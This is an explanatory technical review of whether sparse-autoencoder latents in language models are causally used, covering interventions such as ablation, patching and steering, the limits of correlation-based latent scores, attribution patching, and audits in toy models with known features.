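# Testing whether the latents of sparse dictionaries are causally used by the model

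## What dictionary latents are and what it means for a model to use them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. Its units, called latents, often fire on things that people can name, such as text in Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge, or bugs in computer code. An SAE is also called a dictionary because it describes each piece of activity using only a few entries from a long list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use dictionaries to find out what a language model represents and to explain and change its behaviour. To explain or change behaviour, the model's later computation has to use what a latent stands for, in addition to the latent firing at the right moments.

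### From the residual stream to latents

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) process each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Information in the residual stream can therefore affect the output only either directly, through the output matrix, or indirectly, through a later layer that reads it and writes something in response.

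Two hypotheses connect these vectors to concepts, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, based its method on both. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a meaningful property of the text, called a feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents more features than the space has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. If this is right, single neurons are poor units of study. Consistent with this, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found one neuron that responded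 to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

An SAE is an attempt to recover the underlying directions. Let x be the model's activity at one token. For each latent i, the encoder computes an activation:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, bᵢ is a learned offset, and the activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction of x:

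x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length one, and b₀ is another learned offset. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The second penalises activation, which drives most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several replacements for ReLU, including TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations. Designs also differ in whether eᵢ and dᵢ are the same vector. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mostly forced them to be, expecting that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Bricken's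 and Templeton's groups let the SAE learn them separately.

A dictionary never reconstructs a model's activity completely, and some of what the model uses lies outside the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of the small model Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

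Trained latents don't come with labels. To label one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. Cunningham and colleagues took 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, kept the 20 with the highest activations and showed five of them to GPT-4, which wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on other fragments, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A latent labelled as firing on the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one labelled "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. Labels can also come from the output side, through the logit lens, which multiplies dᵢ by the output matrix and lists the tokens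 whose logits rise most. But most labels come from top-activating texts, and that procedure doesn't use the model's output.

Under the training loss, a direction gets a latent if it helps to reconstruct x, whether or not any later computation depends on it. Bricken and colleagues noted that a latent might therefore reflect structure in the training data "without any relevance to the network's function". They also noted that, because the SAE has no access to downstream effects during training, those effects can serve as an independent check on what it finds.

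### Four claims about one latent

Write F for everything the model computes after the point where the dictionary sits, so that F(x) gives the logits. The causal question about latent i is how F(x) changes when the number fᵢ(x) changes and the rest of x stays as it was, and whether that change is the one the label predicts. People who say that a model "has a latent for" some concept may mean any of four things:

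- Tracking: the latent fires when the concept is present and stays at zero when it is absent.
- Necessity: removing the latent's contribution, fᵢ(x) dᵢ, changes the output in the way the label predicts.
- Sufficiency: adding a multiple of dᵢ where the concept is absent makes the model behave as if it were present, or write about it.
- Reliance: on ordinary text, and at activations that the model itself produces, the output depends on the latent in the role that the label names.

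Tracking can hold when the other three fail. Suppose a model is continuing a recipe whose title is in capital letters. Its first layers register the capitals, because they need to recognise "SOUP" and "soup" as the same word, and they write that fact into the residual stream. Once they have recognised the word, the capitals have no further bearing on how the recipe goes on. The trace stays in the stream all the same, because later layers add to it and need not erase anything. A dictionary trained on a late layer reconstructs x better if it gives the trace a latent, and the label "words in capitals" will be accurate. But if no later layer reads along dᵢ, and the output matrix ignores it too, then the model can lose the latent's contribution, or receive ten times as much of it, and the logits will hardly move. (They may move slightly, because transformers rescale the whole vector before each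 layer reads it.)

A latent can also strongly affect a model's output and still have the wrong label. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model that has seen only data in which all doctors are male and all male people are doctors. One of its neurons causes it to write the masculine article *el*. The labels "doctor" and "male" fit that neuron's activations equally well, and switching it off would change the article whichever label is right. But the model infers gender from profession, the bias an auditor would be looking for, only if the right label is "doctor". The same argument applies to latents. To tell which label is right, someone has to find or write sentences about female doctors or about men who are not doctors.

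Lee and colleagues identify two further problems with such causal claims. Intervening on one unit often changes several behaviours, and the same intervention may work on one input but fail on a similar one. A unit can show either problem and still be necessary or sufficient on the prompts tested. Both problems are evidence against reliance, though, because a unit with a stable role should have specific, repeatable effects.

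Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express these distinctions using Judea Pearl's three rungs of causal questions: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (on this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Their worked example is refusal, a chat model's declining of harmful requests. If some internal activity predicts refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity has an effect under the conditions tested, but this does not show that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that the same change will work on new kinds of attack. Joshi and colleagues place the claim that a latent corresponds to the concept in its label on the counterfactual rung, but the usual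 evidence for it, that the label predicts activations on held-out text, is associational. Tracking is also an associational claim, while necessity and sufficiency are claims about interventions. Reliance requires both interventions and an argument that rival explanations of their results are wrong.

### What each intervention can support

The standard interventions all replace the latent's activation with some other value v and let the model run on:

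x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays unchanged in x′, so a poor reconstruction does not by itself change the output. The interventions differ in which v they use.

Ablation tests whether a latent is necessary by setting v to zero or to a reference value such as the latent's average. On ordinary text, it also gives evidence about whether the model relies on the latent, but a null result is hard to interpret because another latent may carry the same information.

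Patching runs the model on a second prompt and uses the latent's activation there as v, replacing its activation on the first prompt. If the output moves towards the model's output on the second prompt, the latent carries part of the difference between the two prompts. This supports both necessity and sufficiency for that pair of prompts. Patching is also closer to a test of reliance than the other methods because it uses activations that the model actually produced, although the patched activation may never occur naturally in the context of the first prompt.

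Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the latent's decoder direction, so that v = fᵢ(x) + α. It tests whether increasing the latent is sufficient to produce an effect. A large α may push the model into states it never reaches by itself, and an effect in those states is weak evidence that the model relies on the latent.

Clamping holds v at a fixed value, either at every token or only at those where the latent would have fired. Clamping v to a high value at every token, including those where the latent was inactive, tests sufficiency, much as steering does. Clamping v to zero is the same as ablation. A negative value subtracts more of the latent's direction than was present, so it can suppress a behaviour that the latent's ordinary contribution did not affect.

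None of the four establishes tracking, for which one has to look at when the latent fires.

### The causal evidence of 2023 and 2024

The papers that established SAEs as a tool for language models labeled latents and also tested how they affect the model's output. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues tested patching on sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives something to the other, so that the model must supply the right name. They swapped a name, recorded the latents' activations on the altered sentence, and patched them into the original at layer 11 of Pythia-410M. Averaged over 50 examples, patching latents took fewer patches and smaller edits than patching principal components, a standard way of splitting data into directions, to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence. This is evidence about groups of latents, which a search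 algorithm had picked for their effect. For single latents, the paper gave case studies. In one, ablating a latent that fired on apostrophes lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to write "let's" or a possessive.

A month later Bricken and colleagues published a longer study of a one-layer transformer, with a main dictionary of 4,096 latents trained on its MLP activity. Their main example was a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The latent's output weights favoured Arabic characters, but the researchers listed three reasons not to trust this alone: the weights might be too small to matter at real activations, the latent might fire only where other latents had already made those characters very unlikely, and their linear approximation of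 the model's rescaling step might be poor. So they ablated the latent, which worsened the model's predictions of Arabic text. In a separate test, they held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the generated text fitted the label. This is good evidence that the model uses the latent, but the setting is about the easiest there is, because a one-layer model has no later layers between its latents and the logits.

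They also reported two results that went beyond hand-picked cases. The whole dictionary recovered 79% of the reduction in prediction error that the MLP layer provides. This shows that the latents together carry much of what the layer does, but not that each latent does what its label describes. In the second result, Anthropic's model Claude was given only the labels and distinguished the tokens a latent promotes from random ones 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. That test covered many latents, but it relied on output weights and involved no intervention.

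Templeton and colleagues moved to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and mainly clamped latents at every token. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With a latent for code errors at three times its maximum, it produced an error message for a correct program. When they clamped the same latent to a strongly negative value, it gave the output that a faulty program would have had without the bug. Interesting results usually required values outside the range seen in the training data, so these experiments show that the latents can change the model's behavior more than they show that the model normally relies on them. Their ablations are better evidence of reliance. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the five latents with the largest effects concerned Bryant, California,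 capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. The researchers called the example "somewhat cherry-picked".

All three groups had practical reasons for choosing the latents they studied closely. To check a latent against its concept, Bricken and colleagues needed a definition of the concept that a program could apply, which is easy to write for Arabic script or DNA sequences and hard for talk about fantasy games. Templeton and colleagues picked their first examples because they had straightforward interpretations, and wrote that these were "not intended to be a representative example" of the rest. Compute and reading time also mattered, because a full ablation takes a separate run of the model for every latent active at every token, and somebody has to read what a steered model writes. The researchers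 therefore tested mostly latents whose top texts had an obvious common theme. They did not measure how often a latent with an equally obvious theme has no matching effect.

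## Why activation patterns alone do not reveal a latent's effect

Interventions take a lot of compute, so researchers usually choose latents by watching the model run on ordinary prompts. They record each latent's activation and some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, and keep the latents whose activations are most closely associated with that measure. They may measure the association with a correlation, with a rank test (which asks whether activations tend to be higher on high-output prompts than on low-output ones), or with a linear probe, a straight line fitted by least squares to predict the output from the latent. This is better evidence than a label because it takes the model's output into account. But Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that such evidence does not in general determine what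 an intervention on the latent will do, or even whether it will raise or lower the output.

### Two models that agree on every natural prompt

Two models can have the same activations and outputs on every natural prompt but differ in whether the feature a latent reads affects the output. Suppose each model records that a text is in French in two places in its residual stream, always with equal strength. When choosing the next word, the first model's later layers use only the second record, while the second model's use the first. In both models, a latent that reads the first record fires on French text, and its activation rises and falls exactly with the model's tendency to write French. Every correlation, rank test and fitted slope is the same for both, so activations and outputs alone cannot distinguish them. Removing the first record has no effect on the first model but stops the second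 from writing French.

In symbols, let H be the model's activity on a randomly drawn prompt, at the layer where the dictionary sits, and let F(H) be the output of interest, a single number. In the simplest version of the example H = (X, X): there are two coordinates, and they are always equal. The first model computes F(x) = x₂. A probe on the first coordinate fits a line with slope cov(X, X)/Var(X) = 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because F ignores the first coordinate. There is also a whole family of rival models:

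Fₜ(x) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

On natural prompts x₁ = x₂, so the second term is zero and all members of the family give the same output. Adding 1 to the first coordinate changes the output by t, which can be 0, 1 or −5.

The general proof works the same way. Let V be the span of the differences between natural activities (in the example, the diagonal line on which both coordinates change together). Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and a natural activity a, and define F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − a). The added term is zero on every natural prompt, but it changes the average effect of an intervention with average edit ū by ū · ζ. If ū is not in V, we can choose ζ to give the average effect any value. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the models that fit the observations form an equivalence class, and the effect is not identifiable because it differs within the class.

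Researchers who study probes drew a similar distinction earlier, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces to amnesic probing, a method Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They removed the information a probe had found, measured the change in the model's behaviour, and found that a probe's performance need not match how much the model's task depends on that information. Guo and colleagues add a proof that covers any statistic computed from activations and outputs. Steering has a related ambiguity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if later layers ignore a vector v₀ to first order, then steering along v and along v + v₀ has the same first-order effect. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't identify a unique direction as the one the model uses.

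### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on the existence of rival models, so Guo and colleagues assume that if F is a possible response function (a rule that turns activity into output), then so is F plus any affine function (a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant). This is not literally true of transformers with a fixed architecture, because the rescaling step before the output matrix keeps the logits within bounds, whereas an affine function grows without limit. The discrepancy probably matters little in practice, since the argument only requires rivals that match F on natural prompts and have a different slope there, and large networks are flexible enough that such rivals are easy to imagine. Assuming that F is smooth doesn't rule out these rivals, because adding an affine function leaves its curvature unchanged. Under the stronger assumption that F is affine and unaffected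 by every direction in which natural prompts don't vary, an ordinary regression could recover the effect. But whether those directions affect the model's output is part of what an intervention is meant to test.

The proof also requires the average edit to lie partly outside V. Guo and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V in their experiments. But they computed V separately for groups of at most eleven prompts, whose differences can span at most ten directions, while the models' residual streams have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each token position. We would expect a share close to 100% from groups that small, so we can't infer from it how many directions natural text as a whole would cover. If natural text covered all of them, unlimited data could in principle reveal how F slopes around natural activity and the impossibility result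 would not apply, although a probe's slope could still be badly wrong.

### Three sources of error in a probe

To say how wrong, Guo and colleagues compare the probe's prediction with the intervention's first-order effect. Write Δ(H) for the edit, the vector that the intervention adds to the activity. It is the same on every prompt for steering but varies for ablation. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate changes. The attribution of the intervention is the average, over prompts, of the edit multiplied by these slopes:

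α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The probe's prediction, ρ, is its fitted slope times the average change in whatever the probe reads. The difference between them splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

Guo and colleagues give a small worked example for each term. The last column below adds the average effect of making the whole edit.

| Source of error | Natural activity | Output F | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | Attribution α | Full effect |
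|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s: curved response | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c: omitted variable | (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e: edit varies with slope | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

The Stein residual s arises when the response is curved, because the probe measures how the output differs between prompts, while the intervention's effect depends on the slope at each prompt. For example, the curve x³ passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The line through those points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both.

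The French example illustrates the omitted-variable term, c. The probe's slope on the first coordinate includes the effects of everything that changes along with it, while the edit changes only that coordinate. In a language model, the omitted variable is often the activation at another token position. If a latent fires earlier in the prompt but not at the last token, a probe that reads only the last token predicts that ablating the latent will change nothing, even if the answer depends on it.

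The last term, e, appears when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it. Steering doesn't have this problem because its edit is the same on every prompt. In the table, ablation changes nothing when x is 0 and removes 2 when x is 2, where the slope is 1, so the attribution is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. But ablation actually lowers the output from 1 to 0 when x is 2 and leaves it at 0 when x is 0, an average change of −½. The probe happens to be right here, while the attribution is twice the true effect because a straight-line estimate doesn't account for the curve flattening as x falls.

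### Estimating effects from a gradient

The attribution is useful because it is cheap. Testing latents one at a time is slow, and one of the dictionaries that Guo and colleagues used has 131,072 of them. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the shortcut, in a write-up of a project begun at Anthropic. For a single prompt it has three steps:

1. Run the model forwards and store each latent's activation at each token position.
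2. Run one backward pass, the procedure used in training, which works back from the output through the layers and gives the gradient g at every position.
3. For each latent, multiply the proposed change in its activation by dᵢ · g, the slope of the output along the latent's decoder direction, and add up the results over positions.

The proposed change is the new activation minus the old one, which is −fᵢ for ablation. All latents share the same backward pass, so the third step takes almost no extra compute. This method is called attribution patching, and researchers use it to screen candidates when they map circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Unlike the statistics covered by the impossibility result, it uses the model's weights. The gradient differs between F and F_ζ, so the method can distinguish models that look identical when we only observe their activations.

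It is still a linear estimate, and it can miss components that matter. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of such failure. An attention layer may be saturated, so that small changes have almost no effect although a full replacement would redirect its attention, or effects through different routes may nearly cancel in the estimate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out the size of the error. For an edit δ, the leading part is

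½ δ · Qδ

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, a measure of how the slopes themselves change. If the edit doubles, the estimate doubles and this error quadruples. They found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network's response to the edit, and little of it from the component being edited. In GPT-2, one attention head came seventh by its real effect on a name-completion task and 27th by attribution, which underestimated it by a factor of 4.4. Computing the quadratic term takes one more backward pass. Adding it to the estimate moved the head up to twelfth.

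The estimate was much more accurate for latents. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 on the same task, and the attributions correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher. The patched activations came from a similar prompt, so the edits were small. Steering experiments often use much larger edits, as Guo and colleagues' results show.

### How far apart the two are in real models

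Guo and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one public SAE at one layer of each. The prompts came from eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms, few-shot word puzzles and two-digit subtraction, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, a statistical importance test that accounts for correlations between latents, and tested the resulting 756 latent–task pairs on 1,755 other prompts. Within each task they compared only prompts with the same answer and length, because a probe fitted to mixed prompts mostly picks up differences between answers and lengths. The main probe measured how much of the latent's decoder direction was present at the last token.

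For steering, the median ratio of the attribution to the probe's slope was only 2.8% to 4.6%, depending on the model. Sampling noise can make a fitted slope too large, but in a simulation where the true slope equalled the attribution, noise lowered the median ratio only to between 6.7% and 22.6%.

They also checked whether the attribution or the probe's slope matched the effect of real interventions. For each task they took the ten latents with the steepest slopes, giving 380 latent-task pairs, and steered along each latent's decoder direction by a quarter of the natural variation in that direction. The measured response had the same sign as the attribution in all 380 cases, and the median ratio between the two was almost exactly 1. The probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. This is strong evidence about small edits, though a gradient should predict the effect of a small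 enough edit almost by definition.

The attribution is less accurate for larger edits. When the researchers added an amount equal to the latent's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the pairs chosen with FDFI. When they added five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of those pairs and for 39% to 60% of the pairs with the steepest slopes. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment set its latent to ten times its maximum, so there is little reason to trust a gradient to predict the effects of edits like that.

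The researchers then ablated the latents one at a time. Where ablation had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored far below chance mostly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token. Its low score therefore reflects missed effects more than effects opposite to its predictions. Probes that averaged over all positions of the prompt removed nearly all of these misses, but on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models their sign still disagreed with the attribution in 34% to 54% of pairs (about 16% on Llama). Some of that disagreement is noise. Among the 141 FDFI pairs for which the steering attribution and the last-token slope were both clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs. The sign of a well-measured slope was therefore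 usually right, but the observations did not guarantee it.

None of this means that latents which correlate with an output are usually inert. A ratio of 3% shows that the slope is inflated, and the effect may still be large enough to matter. Of the 756 pairs, 548 had an ablation attribution above a thousandth of a standard deviation of the output, which is admittedly a low bar. What the inflated slopes do is make it hard to pick the right latent. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first moved this to 0.353, and ablating the one it ranked 23rd moved it to 0.403, although the second edit was only a quarter as large. (Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, by a rule that required a result in favour of attribution.)

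A comparison of whole sets of latents is more informative. The researchers used each method to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated them together on prompts not used to choose them. The sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but their average effect was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks. FDFI is purely observational, so observation can evidently find latents that affect the answer. The test doesn't show whether the latents have the effects their labels predict, because it counts any large change in the answer's log-probability, including one in the wrong direction.

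### Shapley values as attributions

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are another way to divide an output among latents. A latent's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the latents' values can be added. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP, a standard way of computing these values, on a 32,768-latent SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell from the latents whether a film review was positive, then attributed the classifiers' outputs to latents with SHAP and two gradient-based methods. As a check, they ablated and steered latents in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

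The three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another for the neural-network classifier, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but much less well with the measured effects. Across 116 latents steered at the last token, SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural network. Their correlation with the direction of the effect was not distinguishable from zero for either classifier. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies latents the model uses.

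Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether SHAP could identify the latents whose activations changed when they edited a sentence. They either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from another. SHAP ranked a changed latent above an unchanged one 79% of the time for added clauses and 52% for deleted words, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many latents, each too small to detect.

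These results don't contradict the near-perfect estimates that Zhang and Wang obtained for latents in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed's attributions explain the output of a classifier trained on the latents, and GPT-2 may compute its next word differently. Their evidence also comes from only one model, one layer and one task. Even there, observation gave some information about effects. The raw weights of the linear classifier correlated at 0.41 with the direction in which steering moved the model, more strongly than any attribution method.

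## Tests in small models where the true features are known

Nobody has a list of the features a language model represents. A researcher who finds that changing a latent doesn't affect the output therefore can't tell whether the dictionary learned a wrong direction or the model doesn't use a correct one. Some researchers avoid this problem by building data, or a whole model, from features they chose themselves. They can then check separately whether a latent's decoder direction matches a feature's true direction, whether the latent fires when that feature is present, and whether changing the latent's activation changes the output as changing the feature would.

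Most work with known features stops at the first or second check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, added together about 20 at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on the results. When some features were much more common than others, every kind explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all belonging to the most common features, and the best (TopK) recovered 43%. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger benchmark with 16,384 features and scored direction and firing separately. The SAEs that did best on both scores were comparatively poor at reconstruction. Neither synthetic dataset comes with a model that uses the features, so neither can be used to test effects.

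### An audit of a 32-feature model

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, added the third check. Bal, an independent researcher, trained a tiny network to squeeze 32 numbers into 8 and then restore them:

h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the 32 inputs is a feature, which is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature counts 0.9 times as much in training as the one before it. The trained network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Column i of W is the true direction of feature i, and the output stage uses that same direction to reconstruct the feature.

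Bal then trained dictionaries of 128 latents on h, some with the L1 penalty (the λ term in the training loss given earlier) and some with TopK. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and the closest decoder direction was at least 0.90. With about four latents active at a time, TopK recovered all 22 features and L1 recovered 77% of them. The L1 penalty also made activations too small. When Bal kept the same latents active and refitted only their strengths, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average. Ablating such a latent would presumably leave part of the feature behind.

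With 13 active latents, TopK recovered only 11% of the features, even though its reconstruction error was 34 times smaller than with four. Inputs have only 1.6 active features on average, so a dictionary with 13 active latents can reconstruct an input from many directions that match no feature. Bal deliberately chose this dictionary as a poor one and compared it with the one with four active latents.

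For the ablation test, Bal presented inputs containing only feature i, set the matched latent to zero, and computed a ratio:

ablation specificity = (drop in output i) / (average absolute change in the other outputs)

A ratio near 1 means the ablation affected the target no more than anything else. The steering test starts from inputs without the feature, sets the latent to a fixed value, and compares the rise in output i with the changes in the other outputs. Bal later retrained and re-audited both dictionaries with code designed to give the same result on every run.

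| | k = 4, first audit | k = 4, re-audit | k = 13, first audit | k = 13, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | about 11% | 18 of 22 |
| Matched latents that never fire | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 133.8 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 37.7 | 21.4 | 16.9 |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features are causally inert, comes from the first audit, where 17 of 22 were inert. In all 17 cases, the matched latent did not fire on any of 500 inputs containing its feature, so ablating it could not change anything. The 77% is a share of all best matches, including those below the 0.90 cosine threshold. The abstract describes the inert matches as having passed that threshold, but most of them can't have. If the dictionary recovered 11% of the features, only two or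 three of its 22 matches passed, and Bal names only one inert match that did, with a cosine of 0.92.

The re-audit counts only matches that passed. Among these, the rate is 17% (3 of 18) in the poor dictionary and still 9% in the good one. Bal attributes the changed counts to training ending at different weights. This may not fully explain the change, because recovery in the poor dictionary rose from 11% to 82%, while the standard deviation across three earlier training runs was only six percentage points.

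### Why the matched latents did not fire

Bal's first explanation was competition between latents. Cosine matching compares decoder directions, but the encoder determines whether a latent fires. Under TopK, a latent can therefore have the right decoder direction and still be inactive whenever its feature appears, because other latents have larger pre-activations.

The re-audit gave a different explanation for all five inert matches in the table. The network had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998. Matching ignored the sign, so latent 78 was the best match for both. It fired on every input containing feature 1, with an ablation specificity of 535. It never fired on feature 8, because ReLU removes negative activations. Competition explained only one borderline latent, which passed the recovery bar when the code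 ran on Windows and failed it on Linux.

When Bal forced latent 78 to a negative value, feature 8's output rose with a specificity of 310. Bal concludes that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but good for steering it. That is true of this latent, but one could equally say that it was never a latent for feature 8, and a matching rule that took the sign into account would have rejected it. Since activations can't be negative, the dictionary must use other latents to reconstruct feature 8, if it reconstructs it at all. The audit tested only the best match, and much of the 9% therefore comes from the matching rule.

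These are also failures of tracking, the first of the four claims set out earlier. The toy network's output stage reads every feature the network represents, so it has no equivalent of the capital letters in the recipe, which stay in the residual stream after the model has finished using them. Someone labelling latent 78 from the inputs on which it fires would not have called it feature 8. Neither the 77% nor the 9% measures how often a latent with an accurate label is inert.

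It's also unclear how often dictionaries have the right directions but the wrong activations. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an SAE's simple encoder must sometimes infer the wrong activations where a slower search could find the right ones. But in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with such a search on synthetic data, and it still did worse with the learned directions than with the true ones, where it worked almost perfectly. The main problem in their experiments was therefore the decoder.

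### Accurate latents with no visible effect

Testing whether a model uses a latent that fires correctly requires a model that learned its own computation. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on text generated by three sets of rules: matched brackets, arithmetic with the operator written first, and a small fragment of English. The rules determine what a model has to track, such as how many more expressions will complete a sequence in the arithmetic language.

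One latent fired when exactly one more expression was needed, and its activation had a correlation of 0.972 with that condition. In the English model, the correlations were 0.985 for an adjective latent and 0.999 for an adverb latent. The counting latent was then clamped to its maximum, to zero and to minus its maximum. If the model used this latent, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. In the four examples given, the sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many at every setting. Clamping the adjective latent to eleven different values had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how often the sentences were grammatical.

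This is closer than Bal's audit to the case that matters in practice, because these latents track what their labels describe. Menon and colleagues also fed the model the dictionary's reconstruction in place of its own activity, so the model could have recovered the information from other latents but not from the reconstruction error. Such recovery is quite likely for the adjective latent, since its dictionary allowed 128 latents to fire at once in a 128-dimensional space. It is less likely for the counting latent, whose dictionary allowed 16. The researchers write that most latents have no causal effect, but report interventions only on the counting latent and on latents for parts of speech.

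Menon and colleagues also tried to train a dictionary whose latents would have effects. They mixed the latent activations of two tokens, ran the model on the mixture, and penalised the dictionary if the output differed from the same mixture of the two original outputs. With this penalty, clamping an adjective latent upwards made nouns more common, as it should in a grammar where only a noun can follow an adjective. Latents for verbs and adverbs also had the expected effects. But the proportion of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the interventions began to work, and the method produced no interpretable latents for brackets or arithmetic. They suggest that the penalty favours effects that are nearly linear, whereas counting depends on attention, which is nonlinear.

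### Steering when concepts are correlated

A latent can have several effects in addition to the one its label predicts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested for this in two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using artificial text. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several kinds of SAE on the models' activations while varying how often positive sentiment and science occurred together, from no correlation to perfect correlation.

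The latents looked well separated when judged only by their activations, since most responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many latents, and adding latents to a probe helped little beyond about ten. Some methods stayed about as good at identifying the concepts until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.5. Above that, most methods got worse.

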